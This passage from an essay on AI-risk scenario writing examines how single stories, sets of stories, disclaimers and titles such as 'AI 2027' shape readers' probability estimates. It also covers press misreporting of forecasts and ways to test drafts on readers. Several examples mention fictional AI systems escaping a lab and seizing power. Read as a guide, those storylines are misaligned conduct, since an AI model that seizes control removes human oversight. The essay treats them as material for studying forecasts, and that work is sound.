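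The students' answers did not depend on which two outcomes they explained, as they would have if the students had simply split the difference between their two explanations. In their written reasons, the students also mentioned possibilities they had not been asked to explain. Hirt and Markman conclude that a second explanation makes people realise the result is less predictable than they had thought, so they consider other possibilities. The second explanation did not make the students less confident in their answers.

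Their most surprising result concerns alternatives with the same ending. In an experiment with 548 students and two invented football teams, Norwood and Medway, students who explained a convincing Norwood win then favoured Norwood more than students who explained nothing. Students who explained both a convincing win and a close win for Norwood did not, even though they still remembered more of the facts in Norwood's favour. So an alternative may not need the opposite ending to reduce the first story's influence. *The Trusted System* and *The Handover* both end with people losing control, but reading the second might still make a reader less confident that events will follow the first.

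Adding a second ending to a story may not change readers' estimates if they find that ending implausible. The MIRI commentator thought the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* depended on miracles. A reader who agrees may treat it as the baseball fans treated the Marlins, and believe in the race ending as firmly as if it were the only one. Similarly, a pessimist who includes a weak success story for balance may leave readers more certain of disaster than a convincing one would. A writer could check for this by asking someone who finds success likely to read the story before including it.

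Writers could also ask readers to supply an alternative themselves. For the baseball fans, choosing their own second team worked as well as any other method. But asking for one or two alternatives is better than asking for ten. In an experiment on memory, people who had to recall twelve occasions on which they had been unassertive later rated themselves as more assertive than people who had to recall twelve assertive ones. They seem to have taken the difficulty of finding so many examples as evidence that such occasions were rare. Similarly, a reader who struggles to think of a tenth alternative to a scenario might decide that the scenario is close to inevitable.

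### How a set can weaken each story and strengthen the warning

The unpacking effect and the baseball results are compatible because they concern different estimates. Hirt and Markman measured belief that one team would win. The equivalent in a set of scenarios is belief in one kind of future, which should fall when readers see a second plausible story. Unpacking raises the estimate for an outcome that several kinds of future share. The table uses invented figures and non-overlapping routes to the outcome to show how both effects could occur in one reader.

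| | Before reading | After a seizure story only | After the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | 8% | 25% | 15% |
| Handover | Part of "other routes" | Part of "other routes" | 15% |
| Other routes | 12% | 5% | 8% |
| Losing control by any route | 20% | 30% | 38% |

Compared with the single story, the set of scenarios has made this reader less sure that AI systems will seize power and more worried about losing control. That is a good result for a writer who wanted to move readers' attention from one plot to the general danger, but it will disappoint one who hoped that several stories would make readers more cautious about every claim.

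The football experiment gives some reason to doubt the last row. Students who explained both a convincing win and a close win for Norwood did not give it a higher chance of winning than students who explained nothing, even though they had considered two ways for it to win. This may be because everyone already knows that a team can win by a little or a lot, so neither explanation reminded the students of anything they had overlooked. If so, a set of stories raises the estimate for an outcome mostly when the stories include routes that are new to readers, and retelling the same takeover in another country should have less effect. But Hirt and Markman did not design the experiment to test this, and their students wrote explanations, whereas the people in the unpacking experiments read lists.

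### When a higher estimate is a correction

The reader in the table raised their estimate from 20% to 38%. The fault-tree studies suggest that 20% was too low, because people often fail to allow for possibilities they aren't shown. Support theory gives a reason to suspect that 38% is too high, because people tend to judge something more likely when its description is longer, even if the extra length adds no evidence. The reader would have to examine the routes themselves to judge which estimate is better.

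The increase is a correction if the reader had overlooked a route and has good reason to think it likely. A reader who had imagined only hostile machines may never have considered that banks and ministries could hand over their decisions to AI one at a time for commercial reasons. In that case, the 12% the reader gave to other routes was a guess that didn't include handovers. Evidence that organisations struggle to take such decisions back would justify a higher total.

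The increase is an error if the reader's original 12% for other routes already included handovers. Naming handovers should then have moved points from one row to another without changing the total, unless the story also supplied new evidence. Together, the two rows now total 23%, and being able to picture a handover doesn't justify the extra 11 percentage points.

The same test applies to readers whose estimates hardly change. A specialist who has worked on AI risk for years should learn little from a competent set of scenarios, so a large jump in their estimate would be suspicious. If a legislator who had never thought about the subject doesn't change their estimate at all, the stories might have been unconvincing, or the legislator might have assumed from the start that there were several routes to disaster. A writer can't judge the effect of a set just by whether it makes people more worried.

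An estimate can also be wrong because all the scenarios end in failure. A story in which testing catches a dangerous system, or a treaty holds for thirty years, might lower readers' estimates of the chance of losing control as legitimately as *The Handover* raised them. If a writer measures readers' opinions after showing them five failures and no successes, the results will partly reflect that choice of scenarios.

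### A check on readers' estimates

Before publishing a set, the writer can ask some test readers for their estimates and see whether the numbers fit together. The classes must not overlap, and counts out of 100 futures are probably better than percentages. Readers should estimate the outcome on its own first, since otherwise they may just add up the parts. Here are one reader's answers for the invented set:

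| Question | Futures out of 100 |
|---|---|
| In how many do people lose control by 2050, in any way? | 35 |
| In how many do AI systems seize control? | 20 |
| In how many do people hand it over? | 25 |
| In how many do people lose control in some other way? | 10 |
| In how many is there a deadly disaster, with people still in control in 2050? | 30 |
| In how many does none of these things happen? | 40 |

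The last five answers cover every possible future exactly once, so they should add up to 100%, but they add up to 125%. The estimates for the three ways of losing control add up to 55%, while the reader's direct estimate for losing control was 35%. This reader has raised the estimate for each story without lowering the others.

Showing the reader the conflict and asking which answer has the weakest reasons behind it is better than scaling down all five. Perhaps the 25 for handovers came from one memorable scene about a blackout. Multiplying each answer by 0.8 is quicker, and it brings the total to 100 and the chance of losing control to 44%, but it assumes that the reader has overestimated everything by the same proportion. It also cuts the final category from 40 to 32, even though the fault-tree studies suggest that people already give too little to whatever a list leaves out.

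One more question can detect the conjunction fallacy: in how many of the 100 futures does *The Handover* happen exactly as told, with its eight companies and eleven days of blackouts? If a reader answers 30 but has said that people hand over control in only 25, the answers are inconsistent, because every future that matches the story includes a handover. In that case, the story needs to make clearer which details are arbitrary.

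Answers can pass all these tests and still be too high or too low. The reader who went from 20% to 38% was consistent throughout. To measure how much the choice of stories affects the estimates, the writer can randomly split the test readers into two groups. Before estimating the outcome, one group reads a list of ways to lose control and the other reads a list of ways to keep it. In the support theory example, the first list led to an estimate of 26% and the second to 15%, a difference that came entirely from the wording. People's estimates of AI risk vary so much that a gap of this size between two groups of six could easily be chance, so a writer would need a hundred readers or more to measure it. With fewer, the writer can show each reader both lists and ask which possibilities they had forgotten.

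## Whether readers take a scenario as an illustration or a prediction

A reader can pass all those checks and still misunderstand what the writer is claiming. Some readers will take the Norvane story as an illustration of how people could lose control of AI, while others will take it as the writer's prediction of what will happen. The difference matters most when events depart from the story, because that makes a prediction wrong but only makes an illustration out of date.

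Two AI scenarios have provoked enough public reaction to show how people take them. *AI 2027* started a long argument about what its writers had predicted. Share prices fell shortly after the firm Citrini Research published its memo, and some people blamed the memo.

### What the writers of *AI 2027* claimed

Kokotajlo and colleagues call their scenario "our best guess" on its opening page and say that their goal is "predictive accuracy". They also call it "one of many possible futures" and describe their task as impossible, like predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. They still want people to hold them to what they wrote, because concrete predictions let everyone check years later who was right.

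These statements are consistent. The best guess for the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin is 50, but exactly 50 heads come up only about 8% of the time. A best guess about several years of world history is far less likely to be exactly right. But readers can easily remember one statement and forget the other.

Whether a reader who took the scenario as a prediction misread it therefore depends on what the reader thinks it predicted.

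| What a reader might think the writers predicted | Did they? |
|---|---|
| Superhuman AI will have an enormous impact within ten years | Yes, in the first sentence |
| 2027 is the likeliest single year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Yes, when they published |
| Events will broadly follow the story | Only as a best guess, with great uncertainty |
| AGI will probably arrive by the end of 2027 | No |
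| The companies, months and incidents will be as described | No |

Readers who took *AI 2027* as a forecast were right. Someone who only wanted an illustration would have had little reason to extrapolate trends, publish supporting research, or plan thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. But readers who took it as a confident forecast of a date, or of the whole plot, misread it.

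The MIRI commentator, writing soon after *AI 2027* was published, was more worried that people would miss its main claim. The commentator complained that coverage buried the strong chance its writers saw of everyone being dead, or as good as dead, within six years, and said that whether humans lose control in 2027 or 2028 "hardly matters" by comparison.

### A title with a year in it

People who never read *AI 2027* may still remember its title, which contains a year. Kokotajlo wanted the title to echo *What 2026 Looks Like*, the shorter scenario he wrote in 2021, because *AI 2027* was its sequel and the earlier scenario had held up well. Discussions before the team's naming survey also persuaded him that the title should be short and include "27". In the survey, he ranked *What 2027 Looks Like* first, *Crunchtime 2027* second and *What Superintelligence Looks Like* third. He now thinks only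 the third would have been better than *AI 2027*, and its proposed web address also contained the year.

Yudkowsky, whom the team had interviewed for advice early on, said he had disliked the title *AI 2027* from the start. He thought it would attract attention but damage the team's credibility when 2027 arrived, along with that of other people warning about AI. Kokotajlo replied that the team would probably have changed the title if Yudkowsky had objected before the launch. Others defended it, saying that it summarised the scenario and that no alternative would have attracted as much notice. One commenter argued that if AI progress stalls, calling the story *AI 2029* wouldn't have protected anyone's reputation.

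A title with a year in it probably attracts more readers, but some of them will remember only the year. Whether including the year is worthwhile depends on how many extra readers it attracts and how many remember nothing else, and a survey about which name to use doesn't measure either number.

Another commenter suggested renaming the scenario something like *If AI Was 2027*. Kokotajlo was reluctant because this seemed a lot of trouble just to repeat what the team had said all along, but he allowed that they might have to. He preferred to add scenarios. The team was working on *AI 2032*, which would be about as long and detailed and would represent Lifland's median. He wrote that they ultimately wanted several big scenarios available, because they couldn't keep rewriting one to match their current views.

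A second scenario with a different date would probably do more than a new title to correct the impression that the first is a firm prediction. Someone who sees *AI 2027* next to *AI 2032*, from the same team, can hardly think the team is sure of the year. *AI 2040* doesn't serve the same purpose, because it is mainly a recommendation. Someone who knows only the titles might even think the team had pushed its forecast back thirteen years.

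### The most likely year and the median year

The mode of a forecast is the most likely year for an event, and the median is the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. The two can be years apart, as in this invented forecast for AGI.

| Year in which AGI arrives | Chance | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 18% | 26% |
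| 2028 | 14% | 40% |
| 2029 | 11% | 51% |
| 2030 | 8% | 59% |
| Later, or never | 41% | – |

The mode is 2027 and the median is 2029. The forecaster can honestly call 2027 the most likely year for AGI to arrive while believing there is a 74% chance that it will not have arrived by the end of that year. The median is later than the mode because AGI could arrive decades after 2027 but only a year or two before it.

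*AI 2027* follows the mode, or single most likely outcome. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026) describes how its two main forecasters' median dates for AGI had changed.

| Date of the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, when they began the first draft | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when they published | 2028 | 2031 |
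| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

When the team began writing, Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027, the year of the story, but it moved to 2028 before publication. Lifland's median was never that early. Alexander acknowledged this in his launch announcement for Astral Codex Ten, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He asked whether the team really thought things would move so fast and answered "Sort of no". The team had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and changing it would have been annoying.

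Alexander, one of the five people credited with *AI 2027*, gave even lower estimates. He listed his beliefs in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* after a dispute with someone who had misinterpreted them. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and thinks it probably won't arrive by 2027. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by then, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

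In April 2025, the MIRI commentator predicted that people would look back on the story and think it had been too fast, without understanding that a mode differs from a median. The commentator wished the writers had put this warning somewhere more visible than places like the first footnote.

Since 22 November 2025, a note on the opening page of AI 2027 has explained that the team doesn't know exactly when AGI will be built, that 2027 was their most likely year when they published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. But the page had launched more than seven months earlier, and nearly a million people visited it within weeks. Few of them are likely to have gone back to read the note.

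### How newspapers reported a longer forecast

In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025, AI systems take over all coding about three to five years later than in the team's earlier models, largely because the new model assumes that AI will speed up research less before then. Within weeks, newspapers were reporting that an expert now expected the world to end later.

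The headline of Qubit's *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* (2026) translates roughly as "AI is not developing fast enough, so the apocalypse has to be put off". In the opening sentence, the reporter writes that Kokotajlo prophesied (*jósolta*, a verb also used for fortune-telling) that AI would peak in 2027 and exterminate humanity a few years later to make room for solar farms and data centres. Kokotajlo had described these events, but only in one of two endings.

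Another version includes the caveats but still treats the scenario as a prediction. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian retelling of an article in *The Guardian*, mentions that 2027 was a "most likely" estimate, that other members of the team expected later dates, and that extinction was only one possible ending. But it then contrasts 2027 with the new dates, the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence, and its headline says that the end will come later.

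The AI Futures Project listed errors in *The Guardian*, *The Independent*, *Inc*, the *Daily Mirror* and the *Washington Post*. Some articles implied that the team had been confident AI would reach a milestone in 2027. Others compared the mode of the old forecast with a new figure based on medians. Several attributed the forecast on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although it used Lifland's estimates.

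Confusing the mode with the median can produce a large error. If the forecaster in the invented example makes every date one year later, the mode becomes 2028 and the median 2030. A reporter who compares the old mode with the new median will report a three-year delay. In the real case, a reader who compared 2034 with the year in the title would see a seven-year delay, while Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved by less than three years. Part of the difference comes from comparing different milestones, and the 2034 date probably came from Lifland's settings.

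The team accepted some of the blame, since it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently, and it changed the website to show Kokotajlo's forecast by default. A reader of the post suggested using a fixed vocabulary for probabilities, as intelligence analysts do. That might help with words like "plausible", but it would not have prevented this mistake, because "most likely year" is already an exact term. Printing the median beside it would have been more useful.

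Both Qubit and Antena 3 also noted that the new forecast no longer gave a date for the destruction of humanity. The team built the new model to estimate when AI will reach certain levels of ability, not when humanity will go extinct. The reporters had treated the story's ending as a dated prediction, so the missing date could easily look like a retreat.

### Critics who judged it as a forecast

The introduction to jasmi.news' interview *daniel kokotaljo* distinguishes critics who dispute the predictions from those who object to forecasting by scenario at all. Some of the latter argue that *AI 2027* obscures how much people can still influence events and uses its authors' credentials to make doom seem inevitable. Another thinks forecasts of this kind always mix evidence with advocacy. Better numbers would not resolve these objections, which concern how the scenario form affects readers.

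The commenter titotal, a computational physicist, disputed the numbers. *AI 2027* came with a model of how quickly AI systems would learn to do longer tasks. In one version of it, the length of task they can manage takes 4.5 months to double, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The times form a series that adds up to a finite total:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

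The curve reaches tasks of infinite length after 45 months, even if today's systems could manage only tasks lasting a nanosecond. Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal $500 for pointing out mistakes and agreed to correct most of them, but they maintained that AI systems outperforming human programmers by 2027 was one serious possibility among others.

This was a fair criticism of *AI 2027*, since its writers had offered the model as support for the story. If they had presented the story only as an illustration, a flaw in the curve would have mattered much less. According to jasmi.news, titotal also thought that, given these errors, the project had created a dangerous illusion of certainty. Readers who see code and research supplements may think the story is more certain than its writers do, even if they never examine either.

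Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, dismissed *AI 2027* as a work of fiction, Antena 3 reported. Calling a scenario fiction would also protect it from being judged a failed forecast, but a writer who has claimed predictive accuracy can't use that defence, and Kokotajlo and colleagues did not try to.

### The forecast returns to 2027

Soon after newspapers reported that the apocalypse had been postponed, the forecasts moved earlier again. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Four months later, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. On 10 November, the team published an update subtitled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*.

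The main reason was a report by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, and that AI itself caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. Less than three months earlier, even the team's most aggressive model had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

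All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. They define this as a system so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than stop using it. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they warn that their modelling may contain errors, though probably not ones that would overturn the main conclusions.

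The evidence behind this is hard to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data from METR's report, on the grounds that competitors could use it. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, writes that METR studied only how much AI speeds up AI research. Someone who thinks progress in other fields will depend on slow, real-world data therefore has no reason to change their mind.

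Tadepalli also gives an example of a probability turning into a prediction. He reports the 35–65% range correctly, but then sums it up by saying that the team predicts superintelligence in 2027. The range includes figures below 50%, and it concerns a milestone that the team distinguishes from superintelligence. But the update's own title makes much the same simplification, which makes readers less likely to remember the range.

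The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people have started to treat superintelligence that year as the expected outcome instead of a possibility. In January, readers of the same forecasters had made the opposite error, taking a later date to mean that the danger had gone away.

The team also compared actual progress with *AI 2027* and found that AI was speeding up research by an amount the story does not reach until five months later. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found the reverse when he looked at how long a task OpenAI's systems could complete in the company's own work with 80% success. He concluded that this length had grown much more slowly from June to October than the scenario implies. Both results can be right, because progress in AI research is different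 from the length of tasks AI can complete in daily work. A detailed scenario gives people many numbers to check, and they may disagree about which ones matter.

Checking these numbers does not test the rest of the plot. If a superhuman AI researcher does arrive in 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues will have been right about the pace, which would be impressive, but that would not show that the system wants power or that a committee's vote will decide what happens next. Reporters mistakenly dropped the race ending because the date had moved, and a reader who accepts it because the date was right would also be wrong to judge the plot by its timing.

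### A memo about 2028 and a fall in share prices

In February 2026 Citrini Research, which writes for investors, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an imagined account of an economic crisis caused by AI. Unlike the *AI 2027* team, Citrini called its work a scenario and not a prediction. Share prices fell soon afterwards, and some people blamed the scenario while others gave different causes.

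The trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal. The economist Paul Krugman compared the episode to the 1938 radio broadcast of *The War of the Worlds*, famous for convincing Americans that Martians were invading. If the comparison holds, investors ignored a plain disclaimer and took a story for the truth. But historians dispute that the broadcast caused a mass panic, so it is weak evidence that audiences do this.

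The rebuttal to Citrini's memo doesn't show that anyone misread it. Citrini's disclaimer was about whether the crisis would happen. An economist could accept the disclaimer and still ask whether AI could cause a crisis in the way Citrini described.

The fall in prices seems to be stronger evidence, because the sellers had money at stake, but investors who took the memo as an illustration might also have sold. Suppose, with invented figures, that the crisis would halve a company's value and an investor thought it had a 2% chance of happening. The investor then learns from the memo about a cause they had overlooked, and raises their estimate to 6%. The company's shares are now worth about 2% less to the investor, who still thinks there is a 94% chance that the crisis won't happen.

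A trader might also sell without believing any of the story. One who gives the crisis no chance may still see a 40% chance that other people will sell tomorrow and push the price down by 5%. Holding the shares for another day then has an expected loss of 2%, so if trading costs little, it makes sense to sell now and buy the shares back later. The other traders may be thinking the same way, in which case the price falls even though none of them believes the story, because each thinks somebody else might believe it.

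A lower price could reflect belief in the memo, a sensible response to a new risk, guesses about what others will do, or unrelated news. Better evidence might separate some of these explanations. If shares in companies the memo mentions fell further than shares in similar companies it doesn't mention, the memo would be a more likely cause than general news. A quick recovery would fit with traders guessing about one another, but also with investors believing the memo for a day. Finding out what the traders believed would have required asking them at the time.

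The newspapers have a similar weakness as evidence. Reporters need something new to report, and a forecaster's continued uncertainty makes a poor headline. People who read *AI 2027* as one possibility among many had no reason to write to anyone about it. The errors in five publications' articles show that experienced readers can make these mistakes, but the website had nearly a million early visitors, and we can't use five cases to estimate how many readers do.

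### Testing a draft on readers

A direct test would give people an AI scenario and ask what they think its writers are claiming. None of the experiments described above did this. The ones on fact and fiction labels come closest, but they used stories unrelated to AI. A writer who wants to know how readers will take a particular story will learn more from testing a draft than from these experiments.

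The writer could prepare four versions of the Norvane story and give each reader one of them at random:

- the story with no disclaimer
- the same story with a disclaimer
- the same story with a second ending, in which people keep control
- the same story in a set with two others

All four versions should contain the same account of the escape and the seizure of power, so that readers can answer the same questions about it. The version with several scenarios will be longer than the others. The difference in length doesn't matter if the writer only wants to choose which version to publish. A researcher who wants to know why one version works better would have to make the lengths equal, perhaps by adding neutral background to the shorter ones.

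Readers would then answer five questions, in this order:

1. In one sentence, what are the writers telling you about the future?
2. Do the writers think these events will happen, will probably happen, or could happen, or do they give no view?
3. Suppose 2031 ends and no AI system has escaped from Norvane. Were the writers wrong?
4. In how many of 100 possible futures do people permanently lose control to AI systems by 2050, in any way?
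5. In how many of them does it happen as it does in the story, beginning with an escape from Norvane in 2031?

The first three questions are about what the writers claim, and the last two are about what the reader believes. They are separate because a reader may understand that the writers expect a disaster but disagree with them. The open question comes first so that the later ones can't suggest an answer to it. Its answers are also the closest to headlines, so if many readers write "AI will escape in 2031", newspapers may well do the same.

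The writer should also answer all five questions before seeing readers' answers. For example, the writer may think that loss of control is 35% likely and that the story itself is less than 1% likely. Without a record of the writer's answers, nobody can tell which of the readers' answers to the first three questions are mistakes. If the writer can't decide how to answer the third question, the draft has a problem.

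The test needs a lot of readers. Suppose the writer wants to detect a difference of 5 points between the average estimates for two versions, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points. By the usual standards, a test should find a real difference of that size 80% of the time and report a difference that isn't there only 5% of the time. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula correspond to those two standards, for a test that looks for a difference in either direction:

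readers per version = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 5² ≈ 392

| Difference to detect | Readers per version | Readers for four versions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 98 | 392 |
| 5 points | 392 | 1,568 |
| 3 points | 1,089 | 4,356 |
| 2 points | 2,450 | 9,800 |

Detecting a difference half as large requires four times as many readers. The 25-point figure is an assumption, so the writer should check it on a small group first. With 392 readers per version, the test could also detect a difference of about 10 percentage points in the answers to the second question, for example if 40% of one group and 30% of another say the writers expect these events.

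Four versions can be compared in six pairs. If the versions had no effect, a writer who ran all six tests at the 5% level would have about a one-in-five chance of finding at least one difference. It is better to decide in advance to compare only the plain story with each of the other three versions. Dividing the 5% among those three tests raises the number of readers needed to about 520 per version.

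A fifth group could read something unrelated to AI, so that the writer could see whether the plain story changes readers' estimates of the outcome at all.

The results might look like this, with every figure invented.

| Version | Readers who say the writers expect these events | Average estimate for the story | Average estimate for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclaimer | 55% | 24 | 30 |
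| Disclaimer | 35% | 17 | 23 |
| Two endings | 44% | 17 | 29 |
| Set | 28% | 12 | 36 |

The disclaimer lowered the estimates for both the story and the outcome by 7 points, which suggests that it made readers more doubtful of everything. The second ending also lowered the estimate for the story by 7 points but barely changed the estimate for the outcome. A writer who looked only at the second column would therefore think the disclaimer seemed to work better than the second ending. The set of scenarios lowered the estimate for the story the most and raised the estimate for the outcome by 6 points. That rise could be either a correction or an error.

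If the writer's own figure is below 1%, the average for the story is also much too high in all four versions, so none of them would have solved the conjunction problem for these readers. The writer might do better to replace "2031" with "in the 2030s" or print the probability of the outcome beside the story, then test the draft again.

Few writers can recruit 1,568 people, but interviewing ten or fifteen can reveal a misunderstanding that several readers share, especially through the third question. A sample that small can't measure a difference of 5 points. The writer could also ask the same people only the first question two weeks later, when they may remember the date but have forgotten the disclaimer.

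The title is worth testing separately, which takes less time because nobody has to read the story. Half of a group could see the title *Norvane 2031* and the other half *How We Could Lose Control of AI*, and everyone would then say what they think the writers believe about 2031.
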